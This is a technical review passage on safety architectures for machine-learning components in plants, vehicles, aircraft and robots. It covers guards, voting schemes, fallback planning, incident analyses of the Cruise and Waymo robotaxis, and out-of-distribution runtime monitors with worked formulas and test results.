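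In the backup pattern, a detector has to trigger the change to the backup, so the backup never starts if neither the model nor the detector detects the danger. An independent conventional limit avoids this problem because it is always active. On the tank, a separate pressure switch set to 10 bar would close the valve whatever the model's score, and the model could only close it earlier. Neither trip signal must be able to cancel the other, so a low score could never hold the valve open against the pressure switch.

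The hydrogen system of Flehmig and colleagues uses this arrangement. They argue that faults in the input guard or the AI monitoring may cause unnecessary action but can't make the shutdown unsafe. The arrangement protects against a wrong forecast, but the model and the shutdown take their data from the same sensors, so a stuck gas sensor could give both a false reading. Separate sensors would make the limit more independent of the model.

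### A simple guard around a complex controller

The supervision pattern suits systems in which a learned component controls the equipment directly. For example, if a neural network adjusts the feed to the pressure tank, a short conventional program could block any increase in feed while the pressure is above 9 bar, regardless of the network's output. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) explains that such monitors limit the parts of a system that need a high degree of trust. Engineers can test a program of a few lines far more thoroughly than a network with millions of adjustable numbers.

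In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby (2024) examine when this approach succeeds. They explain that an unmanned aircraft with a learned controller can still be safe if it only has to stay inside a certain block of airspace. This is because systems that don't need machine learning can do the safety work: a conventional navigation system can check the aircraft's position, and a conventional guidance system can override the controller at the boundary.

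A self-driving car is harder to guard in this way because it has to build a model of its surroundings, including the positions of other vehicles and pedestrians, and choose its actions from that model. Conventional software can act as the guard by checking whether a proposed action would cause a collision in the model. But, as Bloomfield and Rushby write, "it does no good to run safety checks against a faulty model". If a learned perception system built the model and missed a pedestrian, even a guard with perfect code would calculate that the road is clear, and the car would hit the pedestrian.

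The guard can avoid this problem by measuring the danger without learned perception. In *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) give the example of automatic emergency braking, which can work with a simple sensor such as radar and a formula for the car's motion. They consider strong assurance feasible within narrow conditions, such as forward collisions on highways below 80 mph.

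Simple guards have serious drawbacks. Emergency braking can react to something harmless, and it brakes hard where slowing gently earlier would have been enough. A sudden stop can also cause a rear-end collision. Emergency braking also covers only some dangers. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which current braking systems gave some protection against rear-end collisions but none against sideways collisions at intersections. They also consider the counterargument that a small set of simple guards might cover most accidents, because although accidents may begin in many ways, the only useful responses in the last second are braking and swerving. This is plausible, but a guard still has to detect the danger in time and choose correctly between the two.

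They also suggest changing the task until a simple guard is enough. A driverless shuttle bus needs sophisticated perception if it shares the road with pedestrians, but not if it runs on its own track. Designers of a new factory or plant often have this freedom, and using it seems a better use of effort than trying to verify a learned perception system.

Where no such change is possible, a guard can be designed for a narrower set of conditions. Bloomfield and Rushby propose several conventional guards, each covering what they call a "micro-ODD". For example, radar with emergency braking might suit city traffic, while longer-range cameras with conventional image processing might suit highways. A selector would activate the appropriate guard, which should reduce false alarms. But the selector becomes critical to safety, because it can switch off the guard that the car needs.

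### Several models and a vote

The redundancy pattern is meant to catch one model's errors with another model. *Automating Safety and Security Co-Design through Semantically-Rich Architecture Patterns* (2022) mentions triple modular redundancy, in which three units perform the same task, as a remedy for both wrong and missing outputs. This works well when one unit's hardware fails, because the other two usually keep working. However, three identical copies of a model can't catch each other's errors, because they all give the same wrong answer to the same input. Redundancy also doesn't protect against a weakness that all three units learned from the same data.

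The models therefore have to differ. The draft of TR 5469 that Egawa and Mariani presented lists ways to achieve this, including separate development teams, training data, labelling rules, sensors and hardware, and different types of AI.

A voting rule then sets how many models must call for a trip. In a one-out-of-two scheme, either model can trip the system. In two-out-of-two, both must call for a trip, and in two-out-of-three, any two are enough. The rules correspond to simple relay circuits in which each model holds a contact closed while it permits operation. Two contacts in series form a one-out-of-two scheme, since opening either one breaks the circuit. Two contacts in parallel form a two-out-of-two scheme.

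Suppose that designers added more models to the EXL-50U tokamak, each with exactly the same error counts as the existing one had in the test, and that each model's alarm latched. The table shows the range of possible results.

| Scheme | A missed trip requires | A spurious trip requires | Missed trips (of 51) | Spurious trips (of 109) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | A miss by the model | A false alarm by the model | 9 | 18 |
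| One-out-of-two | Misses by both models | A false alarm by either model | 0 to 9 | 18 to 36 |
| Two-out-of-two | A miss by either model | False alarms by both models | 9 to 18 | 0 to 18 |
| Two-out-of-three | Misses by at least two models | False alarms by at least two models | 0 to 13 | 0 to 27 |

One-out-of-two voting can only reduce missed trips and can only increase spurious ones, while two-out-of-two does the reverse. Two-out-of-three may improve both, but it can also make both worse, depending on how the models' errors overlap. If the models all fail on the same discharges, every scheme gives 9 missed trips and 18 spurious ones, the same as a single model.

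The results therefore depend on how often the models fail together. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that anyone can establish this in advance. They accept that a group of diverse models is generally more reliable than one model, but some situations are hard for every model. They mention an accident in San Francisco in which a human-driven car threw a pedestrian under the wheels of a self-driving car. Any team's training data are unlikely to include such a scene.

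Designers of a two-out-of-three scheme also have to decide how to count a silent model. They can count its missing answer as a vote to trip. The other two models then form a one-out-of-two scheme, so a trip vote from either one stops the system. If the missing answer counts as a vote to continue, both remaining models must vote to trip, which increases the risk of a missed trip. Only the first option follows the run-permission principle.

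Combining information can introduce errors that no single model made. In 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman walking a bicycle across the road. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the car's sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software gave priority to different sensors at different moments, and its label for her kept changing between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", so it never correctly predicted where she was heading. A vote on whether something was in the car's path might have been more useful than a decision about what it was.

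### Layers of protection

A simple guard can stop the system too often and too abruptly, while diverse models can't provide strong assurance. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a three-layer design from nuclear plants that could be used to combine the two. A control system runs the plant, a limitation system intervenes to keep it within a safe range, and a shutdown system stops it if the others fail. The safety claim depends on the shutdown system alone. The limitation system makes shutdowns, which are expensive and disruptive, less frequent.

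In a car, the middle layer could be a second learned system focused on safety. Suppose the main system takes an object ahead to be a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The middle layer treats every unidentified object as a possible danger, so it could change lanes well before the emergency system would detect an obstruction and brake hard. An error in the middle layer may cause an unnecessary lane change or a sudden stop, but the emergency system remains in place.

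This arrangement seems the most convincing use of diverse models, because they only have to reduce the number of emergency stops, which engineers can measure in service. But the middle layer should have its own perception system. If it shares a model of the surroundings with the main system, neither can respond to a pedestrian who is missing from that model.

### Checking a model of the world while the system runs

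*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving AI systems a safety guarantee based on mathematical proof. The guarantee has three parts: a world model that describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks the actions against both. The guarantee holds only as far as the world model is correct, so the paper also proposes checks during operation.

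A monitor disables the AI system if it finds signs that the world model is inaccurate. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that switching off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous, so a trustworthy backup has to bring the system to a safe state. In their example of an automated car, monitors check whether assumptions about the car's operating conditions still hold. The backup has fewer safety rules to satisfy and relies on weaker assumptions about the environment, so it should be usable when the main model is wrong.

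They also suggest giving the AI system permission to operate only for a limited period. If the verifier doesn't approve it again by the end of the period, operations shut down or change to a safe mode. This is run-permission logic over a longer time, with a verification in place of a fresh score. A simple calculation in the paper helps to explain the benefit of short periods. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, a proof that covers n steps holds in the real world with probability at least

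(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.001, this is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000.

The paper is a proposal, and its section on monitoring does not specify which signs of inaccuracy to look for or how large they must be. An obvious candidate is a trigger that fires when the world model's prediction error is large. Bloomfield and Rushby favour a perception system with such a trigger. It uses its model to predict the next sensor data and starts a slower, more careful analysis when the error is large. If a car ahead suddenly disappears, for example, the analysis may conclude that an undetected vehicle is hiding it and add that vehicle to the model.

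Bloomfield and Rushby also describe how such a check can fail. Suppose the perception system can't recognise white trucks against clouds. The world model then predicts a view without the truck, which matches the processed sensor data, so the residual stays small until the collision. They expect testing and a variety of sensors to make such blind spots less common. A conventional guard that measures the distance to an obstacle without having to recognise it doesn't have this blind spot, but it protects only against the kinds of collision its designers planned for.

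## When is stopping safe, and when must the system keep running?

Wiring that stops the system when a score is missing or invalid is useful only if stopping is safe. A simple test has three conditions: a safe state exists, the system can reach it in time from every operating condition, and it can stay there safely until someone can repair or restart it. A system that meets all three can use a fail-safe design. Any other system needs a fail-operational design, at least until it reaches a state where it can stop safely.

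### From a press to a ventilator

The table applies the test to four machines.

| | Does a safe state exist? | Can the machine reach it in time? | Is it safe to stay there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial press | Yes, with the ram at rest | Yes, if the ram can stop in mid-stroke | Usually, unless someone is trapped |
| Road vehicle | Yes, parked away from traffic | Depends on speed, traffic and the roadside | Not in a traffic lane |
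| Aircraft in flight | Only on the ground | Sometimes not for hours | Yes, once it is clear of the runway |
| Ventilator for a patient who can't breathe | Not while the patient depends on it | No | No |

The press comes closest to the ideal. Suppose a hand moves at 2 metres per second and the ram takes 0.2 seconds to stop. The hand can travel 0.4 metres in that time, so the sensor that detects it must be at least that far from the ram. If a camera model needs another 0.3 seconds to recognise the hand, the distance grows to 1 metre. An inspector can measure these speeds, times and distances. Some older presses still fail the second condition because their clutch can't disengage until the ram has finished its stroke.

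A car travelling at 100 km/h and braking at 6 m/s² stops in about 4.6 seconds and 64 metres. It may then be stopped in a lane where other drivers expect to travel at 100 km/h. *Automated vehicles* (2026) examines what happens after such a stop. On the hard shoulder, the risk is only slightly above the accepted level, so a remote operator doesn't have to decide immediately. In a traffic lane, the operator may have to choose between leaving the car in an unacceptable position and moving it at an unacceptable risk.

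An aircraft an hour from the nearest airport needs its essential functions to work for another hour. If a ventilator stops, the patient has only minutes. Some ventilators open a valve to the room's air when they lose power, but this helps only a patient who can still breathe unaided.

Whether stopping is safe can also change from one moment to the next. An aircraft can brake to a stop while taxiing but not while flying. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, notes that an immediate stop may suit a stationary robot arm but endanger a robot that is balancing, carrying a person or holding something hot. Designers therefore have to apply the test to every operating condition, including rare ones.

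### Alternatives to an immediate stop

In degraded operation, the system continues with reduced abilities. A robot might move more slowly, stay in a smaller area or stop using a skill that depends on the suspect model. Slowing down is effective because halving the speed removes three-quarters of the kinetic energy.

A backup controller keeps the essential function going in a simpler way. If a learned controller adjusts a ventilator to each breath, its backup could deliver 12 breaths a minute at a volume the doctor sets. This is less comfortable but keeps the patient alive until staff arrive. The backup needs its own power and sensors, or the fault that stopped the main controller may stop it too. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* adds that robots should keep enough battery charge for a safe recovery, and balance, braking and load support should still work if the network fails.

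Self-driving cars use a minimal-risk manoeuvre, such as slowing down, pulling over and switching on the hazard lights. SAE J3016, the standard vocabulary for driving automation, calls the resulting stopped state a minimal risk condition. Safety engineer Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that this term is misleading because it only means a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) warns that the manoeuvre itself can be unsafe if the vehicle doesn't assess its surroundings first.

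Designers can also arrange several responses in stages. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) proposes a four-step ladder for a robot that finds no action it can accept as safe:

1. It makes a braking manoeuvre that engineers have checked in advance for every state in its operating range.
2. It reverses to the last position where a safe action was available.
3. It searches again, with more candidate actions and a shorter planning horizon.
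4. It asks a person to take over by remote control and saves its recent observations for analysis.

The design assumes that the first step always works, so the later steps seem mainly useful for getting a stopped robot moving again. Other systems start with the mildest response. On the pressure tank, for example, the first step could reduce the feed and the second could close the shutdown valve.

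Each stage uses time that a later one may need. In the earlier tank example, the valve had to receive its command within 50 seconds of the pressure starting to rise. If the first stage waits 20 seconds to see whether reducing the feed is enough, 30 seconds remain. A separate timer should start the second stage so that a fault in the first can't delay it.

### Keeping a fallback within reach

A fallback that was safe a moment ago may no longer be available when an alarm comes. A delivery drone can land safely if its camera model fails over a field, but not if the drone has already reached a busy road.

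*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) addresses this problem by changing how the system behaves before anything goes wrong. The method uses model predictive control (MPC), in which a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first action and then plans again with new measurements. A neural network estimates the system's state, such as its position, from camera images. The method assumes that some simpler measurements, such as speed, stay accurate if the network fails.

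Before operation, the designers make two choices. They set a limit on the error they will tolerate in the network's estimate, and they define a recovery set. This is a set of safe states in which the system can remain indefinitely using only the simpler measurements. For a drone, it could be every state in which the drone is at rest on safe ground. In symbols, if x is the state, g(x) the simpler measurements, w a disturbance such as wind, π the recovery rule that chooses an action, and f the function that gives the next state, the recovery set R must satisfy

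f(x, π(g(x)), w) ∈ R for every x in R and every possible w

The controller makes two plans at every step. The normal plan carries out the task using the network's estimate. The fallback plan leads to the recovery set using only the simpler measurements, and it must get there without breaking a safety rule, for every disturbance and for every estimation error within the limit. Both plans must begin with the same action, so that after taking it, the system can still follow the rest of the fallback plan if an alarm comes.

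A monitor compares a warning score with an alarm level that the researchers calibrate on recorded runs. If the monitor raises an alarm, the controller stops using the network, follows the stored fallback plan to the recovery set and stays there.

A driverless cart illustrates how this restricts normal operation. The cart is heading for a wall and uses its camera to steer around it. Without the camera, it can only brake, so its recovery set is standing still. It brakes at 2 m/s² and makes a new plan every half second, and its distance estimate can be wrong by up to 1 metre. When the estimate is 10 metres, the wall may be only 9 metres away. The cart travels for half a second at its current speed v before braking, so it needs

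0.5v + v²/(2 × 2) ≤ 9

This limits its speed to about 5 m/s. A controller that relied on the camera might approach at 8 m/s, and would need 20 metres to stop if the camera failed. The slower approach adds some time to every trip, even when the camera works perfectly.

Sinha and colleagues tested the method in two simulations. In the first, a drone tried to land using its camera, with flying away as the fallback. When the camera's position estimate failed, the drone aborted the landing and climbed, while a standard controller that assumed reliable perception crashed. In the second, the drone had to cross a road with safe landing areas on both sides. It slowed down and kept the near side within reach until it found a plan that could reach the far side. A controller that looked for a fallback only after the failure came down on the road. Both tests used a perfect monitor, so they show the value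 of planning ahead but don't measure how well a real monitor detects failures.

A third test used an imperfect monitor in a realistic flight simulator. An aircraft taxied along a runway and estimated its position with a neural network trained on 40,000 images from clear mornings. It had to stay within 6 metres of the centre line, and its fallback was to brake to a stop. Rain, snow or darkness could make the estimates unreliable. Sinha and colleagues calibrated the monitor on 100 runs and tested it on 900 others. The rate of missed perception faults stayed below the calculated limit at every setting. With the limit at 5%, the monitor almost never stopped the aircraft unless the network's error had exceeded the tolerance.

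With a limit of 10%, the aircraft never broke the 6-metre rule. In more than 80% of the runs where it stopped, it would have failed if it had continued. Up to a fifth of the stops were therefore unnecessary, even though most of them probably followed a real perception error.

These are strong results for so little calibration data, but a 10% limit would be far too high for many safety functions. The guarantee also weakens if conditions in service differ from those in the calibration runs. Like any backup triggered by a detector, the fallback plan doesn't help if the monitor misses the fault. The monitor's score was an autoencoder's reconstruction error, and Bouman and Heskes found that this kind of error can be small for abnormal inputs. The guarantee covers only the safety rules that the designers wrote down. An aircraft stopped on a runway meets the 6-metre rule indefinitely, but it isn't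 safe there if another aircraft is about to land. The method also has no way to return to normal operation after an alarm.

### Choosing a fallback during operation

The methods so far use fallbacks that designers chose in advance. Choosing them in advance is difficult when the right response depends on what an unusual object means. For example, a ship's collision-avoidance system can steer around a small boat but may not identify the boat's flag as a warning that divers are in the water.

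In *Foundation models on the bridge*, Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025) let a vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, choose the fallback for an autonomous vessel. After a fast monitor raises an alert, conventional software draws several short, numbered routes on the camera image, keeping only those that stay on open water. The model chooses one of these routes or tells the vessel to hold its position. A human operator can take over at any time with a joystick.

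The system is meant to cover the time until the operator takes control. Christensen and colleagues cite experiments on highly automated inland vessels which suggest that a takeover can take more than 20 seconds even in simple situations. They tested several models on 40 harbour scenes, and those that answered in under 10 seconds were almost as good at interpreting the scenes as slower ones. The system's choices matched human judgement better than those made by simple rules based only on geometry, and it kept the vessel further away from fires. A trial on the water showed that the whole sequence, from alert to human takeover, could work.

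Forty scenes and one vessel are enough to show that the idea is feasible, but not how often the model would choose badly. A vessel moving at 2 m/s travels 20 metres while waiting 10 seconds for the model's answer, so it also needs a safe action to take while it waits. Restricting the model to routes on open water prevents it from steering into a quay, but still allows a route through a group of divers. The restriction therefore gives the least protection in situations that require the model's judgement.

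### The Cruise collision: a stop followed by a pull-over

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres), according to the investigation report that Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator. Koopman reconstructed the sequence from that report and its attached engineering analysis.

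| Time from the taxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −0.78 s | The pedestrian enters the taxi's lane |
| −0.25 s | The software commands braking and steering |
| 0 s | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h), and the software classifies this as a side impact |
| 1.78 s | The taxi comes to a stop |
| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over, with the pedestrian underneath |
| Within 5 s | Remote staff connect and find the taxi already moving |
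| 5.8 s | Wheel slip triggers a degraded mode that slows the taxi |
| 8.8 s | The taxi stops for good |

According to the engineering analysis, the taxi would have avoided hitting the pedestrian if it had begun its first stop as soon as she entered the lane, although Cruise described the collision as unavoidable. The software commanded braking about half a second after she entered, once it had detected an obstacle and assumed that it might be a person.

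The taxi dragged the pedestrian because it moved again after stopping. Pulling over can be sensible after a minor side impact, since it clears the lane, but the software applied that response to the wrong kind of collision. The engineers found no hardware or software failure, which fits Burton's description of an insufficiency in an otherwise working system. The taxi's left side camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software didn't identify them as part of a person.

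The manoeuvre could have continued for up to 100 feet (30 metres) if her body hadn't made a wheel slip. The taxi had paused for only a twentieth of a second, which gave remote staff no chance to approve any further movement. Koopman argues that the taxi should at least have waited for their approval.

*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) lists this collision in a table of incidents involving stopped vehicles. The timeline, however, seems to support stopping, because staying still would have been much safer than the manoeuvre intended to reach a better place to stop. After a collision, a car needs good evidence that nobody is underneath or in front of it before it moves again.

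### The Waymo outage: too many requests at once

Waiting for human approval can leave a vehicle stopped in traffic, as happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. A fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, and many traffic lights went dark. Fortune (2025) reported that some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the middle of intersections, forcing other drivers to swerve around them.

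Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains the cause. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation before proceeding. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day. So many cars requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and the delays added to the congestion. Waymo temporarily suspended its service and directed the cars to pull over and park.

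A small shortage of staff can produce long delays. Suppose remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute, but 25 arrive each minute. The queue grows by 5 a minute, so after an hour 300 cars are waiting, and the next one will wait 15 minutes. The same team would have no queue on a normal day if 10 evenly spaced requests arrived each minute. Waymo didn't publish the number of requests or the length of the delays, so the real figures may have been quite different.

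The cars detected their uncertainty and requested help, so this was not a silent failure. But one event caused the same uncertainty in many cars, and dozens of cars waiting at intersections can block a city's streets, whereas a single one is only a nuisance. For a fleet, the third condition of the test must therefore be that many vehicles can safely stay where they are at the same time.

Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power outages so they could cross dark intersections more decisively. This should reduce stops, but it also means people check fewer of the software's decisions.

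Tandon and colleagues collected other public reports of the problem. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in San Francisco's North Beach neighbourhood and blocked its narrow streets. In 2026, a driverless car in Austin reportedly obstructed an emergency medical vehicle on its way to a fatal shooting. Tandon and colleagues argue that the usual reliance on stopping assumes everyone else can adapt to a stationary car. They want cars to recognise gestures and instructions from police officers and other people directing traffic. That would help in some of these cases, but the fallback would then depend on another learned model, which could misread a gesture. These reports can't show how many collisions the same cautious stopping prevented.

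### Should the system stop when in doubt?

The best argument for stopping is that engineers can verify it. They can measure how long a press or a slow robot takes to stop at every speed and load, and the result doesn't depend on why the model failed. For a system that keeps running, engineers need evidence that its backup works in the situation that made the main model fail, and they may not know what that situation will be. If the system can choose between several fallbacks, they also have to consider what happens when it chooses the wrong one.

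A system may need to keep running because stopping it can create hazards, such as a rear-end collision or a blocked ambulance. Restarting can also be dangerous, as in a chemical plant, which goes through unusual temperatures and pressures during start-up.

Frequent stops also tempt operators to bypass the protection. They may disconnect a sensor, raise the threshold or switch the model off to keep production going. Suppose a shutdown system misses only 5% of demands but causes so many spurious trips that operators bypass it 20% of the time. If demands are equally likely at any time, the share it misses is

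0.20 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.24, or 24%

A less sensitive system that misses 10% of demands would be safer if nobody bypassed it. The first system's true miss rate could be higher than 24%, because operators are most likely to bypass a shutdown when the process is unsettled and alarms are frequent.

Designers can make bypassing less harmful. A bypass can expire after a few minutes, or work only while the machine runs slowly and an operator holds down a button. An independent conventional limit can stay active during the bypass. But these measures don't remove the reason for the bypass, so designers also need to know how often the system stops and why. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* recommends reporting the frequency of fallbacks alongside the collision rate. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* separates justified interventions from unnecessary interruptions, which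 helps designers find stops they can safely remove.

Stopping remains the better default for a machine that passes all three parts of the test, such as a modern press. For a car, stopping is often only the first stage, and the design has to include a way to leave an unsafe position without repeating Cruise's mistake. An aircraft in flight or a ventilator needs a backup that engineers have tested as thoroughly as they would test a shutdown, because the backup keeps people alive when the model fails.

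## Can a detector of unfamiliar inputs tell when the model should not be trusted?

A backup can take over only if something triggers the switch, and a model that is confidently wrong will not trigger it. Many designs therefore add a runtime monitor, which separately checks the model's inputs, internal values or outputs during operation. Much of the research concerns monitors that look for out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which are unlike the training data. Designers hope that a model is reliable on familiar inputs and unreliable on unfamiliar ones, so that a measure of unfamiliarity can trigger the backup when the model does not.

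### Outside the design conditions, unfamiliar, or wrong

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, distinguish three questions that a monitor can answer:

- Is the system within its operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions under which it is meant to work?
- Does the input resemble the training data?
- Is the model likely to be wrong on this input?

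An ODD monitor can often apply plain rules to data from other sensors, such as a limit on speed or position. An OOD monitor compares the input with the training data. An out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor looks for signs of error in the model's internal values or its output. The scope of a model f is the set of inputs x for which its answer f(x) equals the correct answer Ω(x):

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

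Two models trained on the same data can have different scopes, because they make different mistakes.

The table shows how the answers can differ for a model that reads road signs. Its first three cases come from *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025).

| Case | Within the ODD? | Like the training data? | Is the model right? |
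|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese sign, seen by a car built for Europe | No | No | Probably not |
| A rare European sign with very few training images | Yes | Barely | Perhaps not |
| A sign in the training data that the model failed to learn | Yes | Yes | No |
| A slightly overexposed picture of a well-known sign | Yes | No | Usually |
| A night picture like many in the training data, in a car approved only for daylight | No | Yes | Usually |

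The sign that the model failed to learn to recognize is the most dangerous case, because nothing about it would trigger either an ODD monitor or an OOD monitor. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, a 2024 paper on monitor thresholds, points out that even the training set usually contains examples the model gets wrong. The overexposed picture causes the opposite problem, where a monitor rejects a correct answer.

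It is also unclear where unfamiliarity begins. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened a set of small photographs step by step. The model classified 93.7% of the originals correctly, and its accuracy fell to 80.4%, 55.2% and then 37.9% as the brightness factor rose from 2 to 4. These figures don't show a point at which the pictures become out-of-distribution, so anyone who builds a test set has to choose one.

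The vocabulary isn't settled either. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) starts from guidance by the European aviation regulator EASA, which lists the input, the output and the "situation representation" as things to monitor. The paper calls an input out-of-model-scope if it doesn't activate the internal features on which the model's answer normally relies. This doesn't test whether the answer is correct, since the features could be active and the answer still wrong.

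### How the detectors calculate a score

Suppose a camera at a robot cell feeds a classifier with three categories: person, transport vehicle and empty floor. For each image, the last layer of the network produces three raw scores called logits, z₁, z₂ and z₃. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃))

The simplest detector uses the maximum softmax probability, which is the largest of the three, and rejects an image if this value is low. The energy score uses the same logits but keeps their overall size:

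S = ln(exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃))

A low S marks the image as unfamiliar. The logits below are invented to show how the two scores can disagree.

| Image | Logits (person, vehicle, floor) | Maximum softmax probability | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary vehicle | 2, 8, 1 | 0.997 | 8.0 |
| A person next to a vehicle, as in many training images | 6, 6, 1 | 0.498 | 6.7 |
| A person under a reflective sheet, unlike any training image | −5, 1, −6 | 0.997 | 1.0 |

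With a threshold of 0.9, the softmax detector rejects the familiar scene with a person and a vehicle and accepts the person under the sheet as a vehicle. Softmax depends only on the differences between the logits, which are the same for the sheet and the ordinary vehicle. With a threshold of 4, the energy score gives the right result for all three, but it would also fail if the sheet produced a logit of 8 for "vehicle".

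Other detectors measure how far an input lies from the training data. With images, they usually work on features, the numbers that the network computes just before the logits. The Mahalanobis distance allows for the way the training data spread. If h holds the features of the input, μ their averages over the training data, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together, then

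d² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

For a classifier, designers calculate the distance to the average of each category and take the smallest.

The pressure tank gives a simple example with two readings. Let a be the pressure and b the temperature, each counted in standard deviations from its average, with a correlation of 0.9 because they normally rise together. The formula becomes

d² = (a² − 1.8ab + b²) / 0.19

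If both readings are 2 standard deviations high, d is about 2.1. If the pressure is 2 standard deviations high and the temperature is 2 low, d is about 8.9, although each reading on its own is no more unusual than in the first case.

The Mahalanobis distance can be misleading when the training data form separate groups. Suppose a tank always runs within 0.2 bar of either 5 bar or 9 bar, and spends equal time at each. The average is 7 bar, so a detector that treats the data as one group would rate a reading of 7 bar as perfectly normal. A nearest-neighbour detector avoids this error by measuring the distance to the closest training examples, often to about the fifth closest to reduce the effect of stray points. At 7 bar, that distance is at least 1.8 bar. However, the system has to store the training examples, or a good selection of them, and search them for every new reading.

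The reconstruction error of an autoencoder is the squared distance between an input x and its rebuilt version x̂:

e = ‖x − x̂‖²

If the network rebuilds an input of (3, 5) as (3.2, 4.6), the error is 0.2² + 0.4² = 0.20. Bouman and Heskes showed that this error can be zero for inputs far from the normal data.

An ensemble is a group of models trained separately for the same task, and its members may disagree about an unfamiliar input. Designers can measure the disagreement with entropy H, which is 0 for a certain answer and 1 bit for an even choice between two:

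disagreement = H(average of the predictions) − average of H(each prediction)

If one model gives "person" a probability of 0.98 and another gives it 0.02, their average is 0.5, with an entropy of 1 bit. Each model's own entropy is only 0.14 bits, so the disagreement is 0.86 bits. The disagreement is 0 if both models give 0.5, but also if both are certain of the same wrong answer.

The last method sets limits on internal activations, the values the network computes on the way to its answer. Engineers record the lowest and highest value of each activation over the training data, and the monitor rejects an input if any activation falls outside its range. If the ranges are 0.1 to 0.8 and 2.0 to 3.5, the monitor accepts activations of 0.5 and 3.0 but rejects 0.5 and 4.1. The ranges form a box, so the monitor also accepts combinations in the corners of the box, even if those combinations never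 occurred in training.

Guérin and colleagues improved such a monitor by leaving out the training examples the model had misclassified. The network they describe misclassified only 127 of its 50,000 training examples, but these tended to be outliers and stretched the box. Leaving out such examples raised the average share of the model's errors that the monitor detected from 75% to 77%, while the share of its alarms that were justified stayed at 68%.

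### Three monitors on a landing approach

Dario and colleagues tested one monitor of each kind, connected in series, on runway detection. The model draws a box around the runway in an image taken during landing, and a landing system could use the box to work out the aircraft's position.

The ODD covers runways with distinctive markings, fully visible in clear daylight. The aircraft must also be inside an approach cone that belongs to exactly one runway. The cone extends from 0.08 to 3 nautical miles (about 150 metres to 5.6 kilometres) from the runway and up to 4° to either side, with further limits on the angle of descent and the aircraft's attitude.

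The training data came from a public collection of 12,212 synthetic images made from Google Earth. Dario and colleagues checked the images against the stated ODD by the cone alone, and only 7,868, about 64%, met it. An OOD monitor fitted to the whole collection would have learned to accept many conditions that the designers had ruled out. The researchers removed the images outside the ODD and divided the rest by runway, because pictures of the same runway are too similar to count as independent. They trained a small detection network, YOLOv5-n, on 6,410 images of 22 runways and used 1,458 images of five others for validation. The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 new runways, including some images outside the ODD.

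The three monitors worked as follows:

1. The ODD monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were inside the cone. It had no information about the weather.
2. The OOD monitor measured four properties of each image: brightness, saturation, entropy (here a measure of how varied the pixels are) and the amount of edges. It rejected an image if any of them was extreme compared with the training images.
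3. The OMS monitor set limits on the network's last internal values, using several boxes fitted only to correct detections.

The researchers counted a predicted box as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least 70% of the area the two boxes covered together. By this strict standard, the model was wrong on 20.2% of the test images. The paper also reports that the model found 78.1% of runways, which would imply a slightly higher error rate. In the table, the first three columns of figures are percentages of all test images, and the last column is calculated from them.

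| Monitors | Wrong and rejected | Wrong but accepted | Correct but rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 20.2 |
| ODD | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 19.6 |
| OOD | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 19.9 |
| OMS | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 18.1 |
| ODD + OOD | 7.4 | 12.7 | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| ODD + OMS | 7.4 | 12.7 | 20.3 | 17.6 |
| OOD + OMS | 7.1 | 13.1 | 20.2 | 18.0 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 17.7 |

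Together, the monitors rejected almost half of the images that the model had read wrongly. Dario and colleagues conclude that the three kinds complement each other, since a combination catches nearly as many errors as its members' separate catches added together. But the combination also rejected many images that the model had read correctly, amounting to 31.1% of all images, and the model was hardly more accurate on the accepted images than on the full set. The wrongly read images that the combination caught made up 9.7% of all images, and rejecting the same number of images at random would have caught 8.2%.

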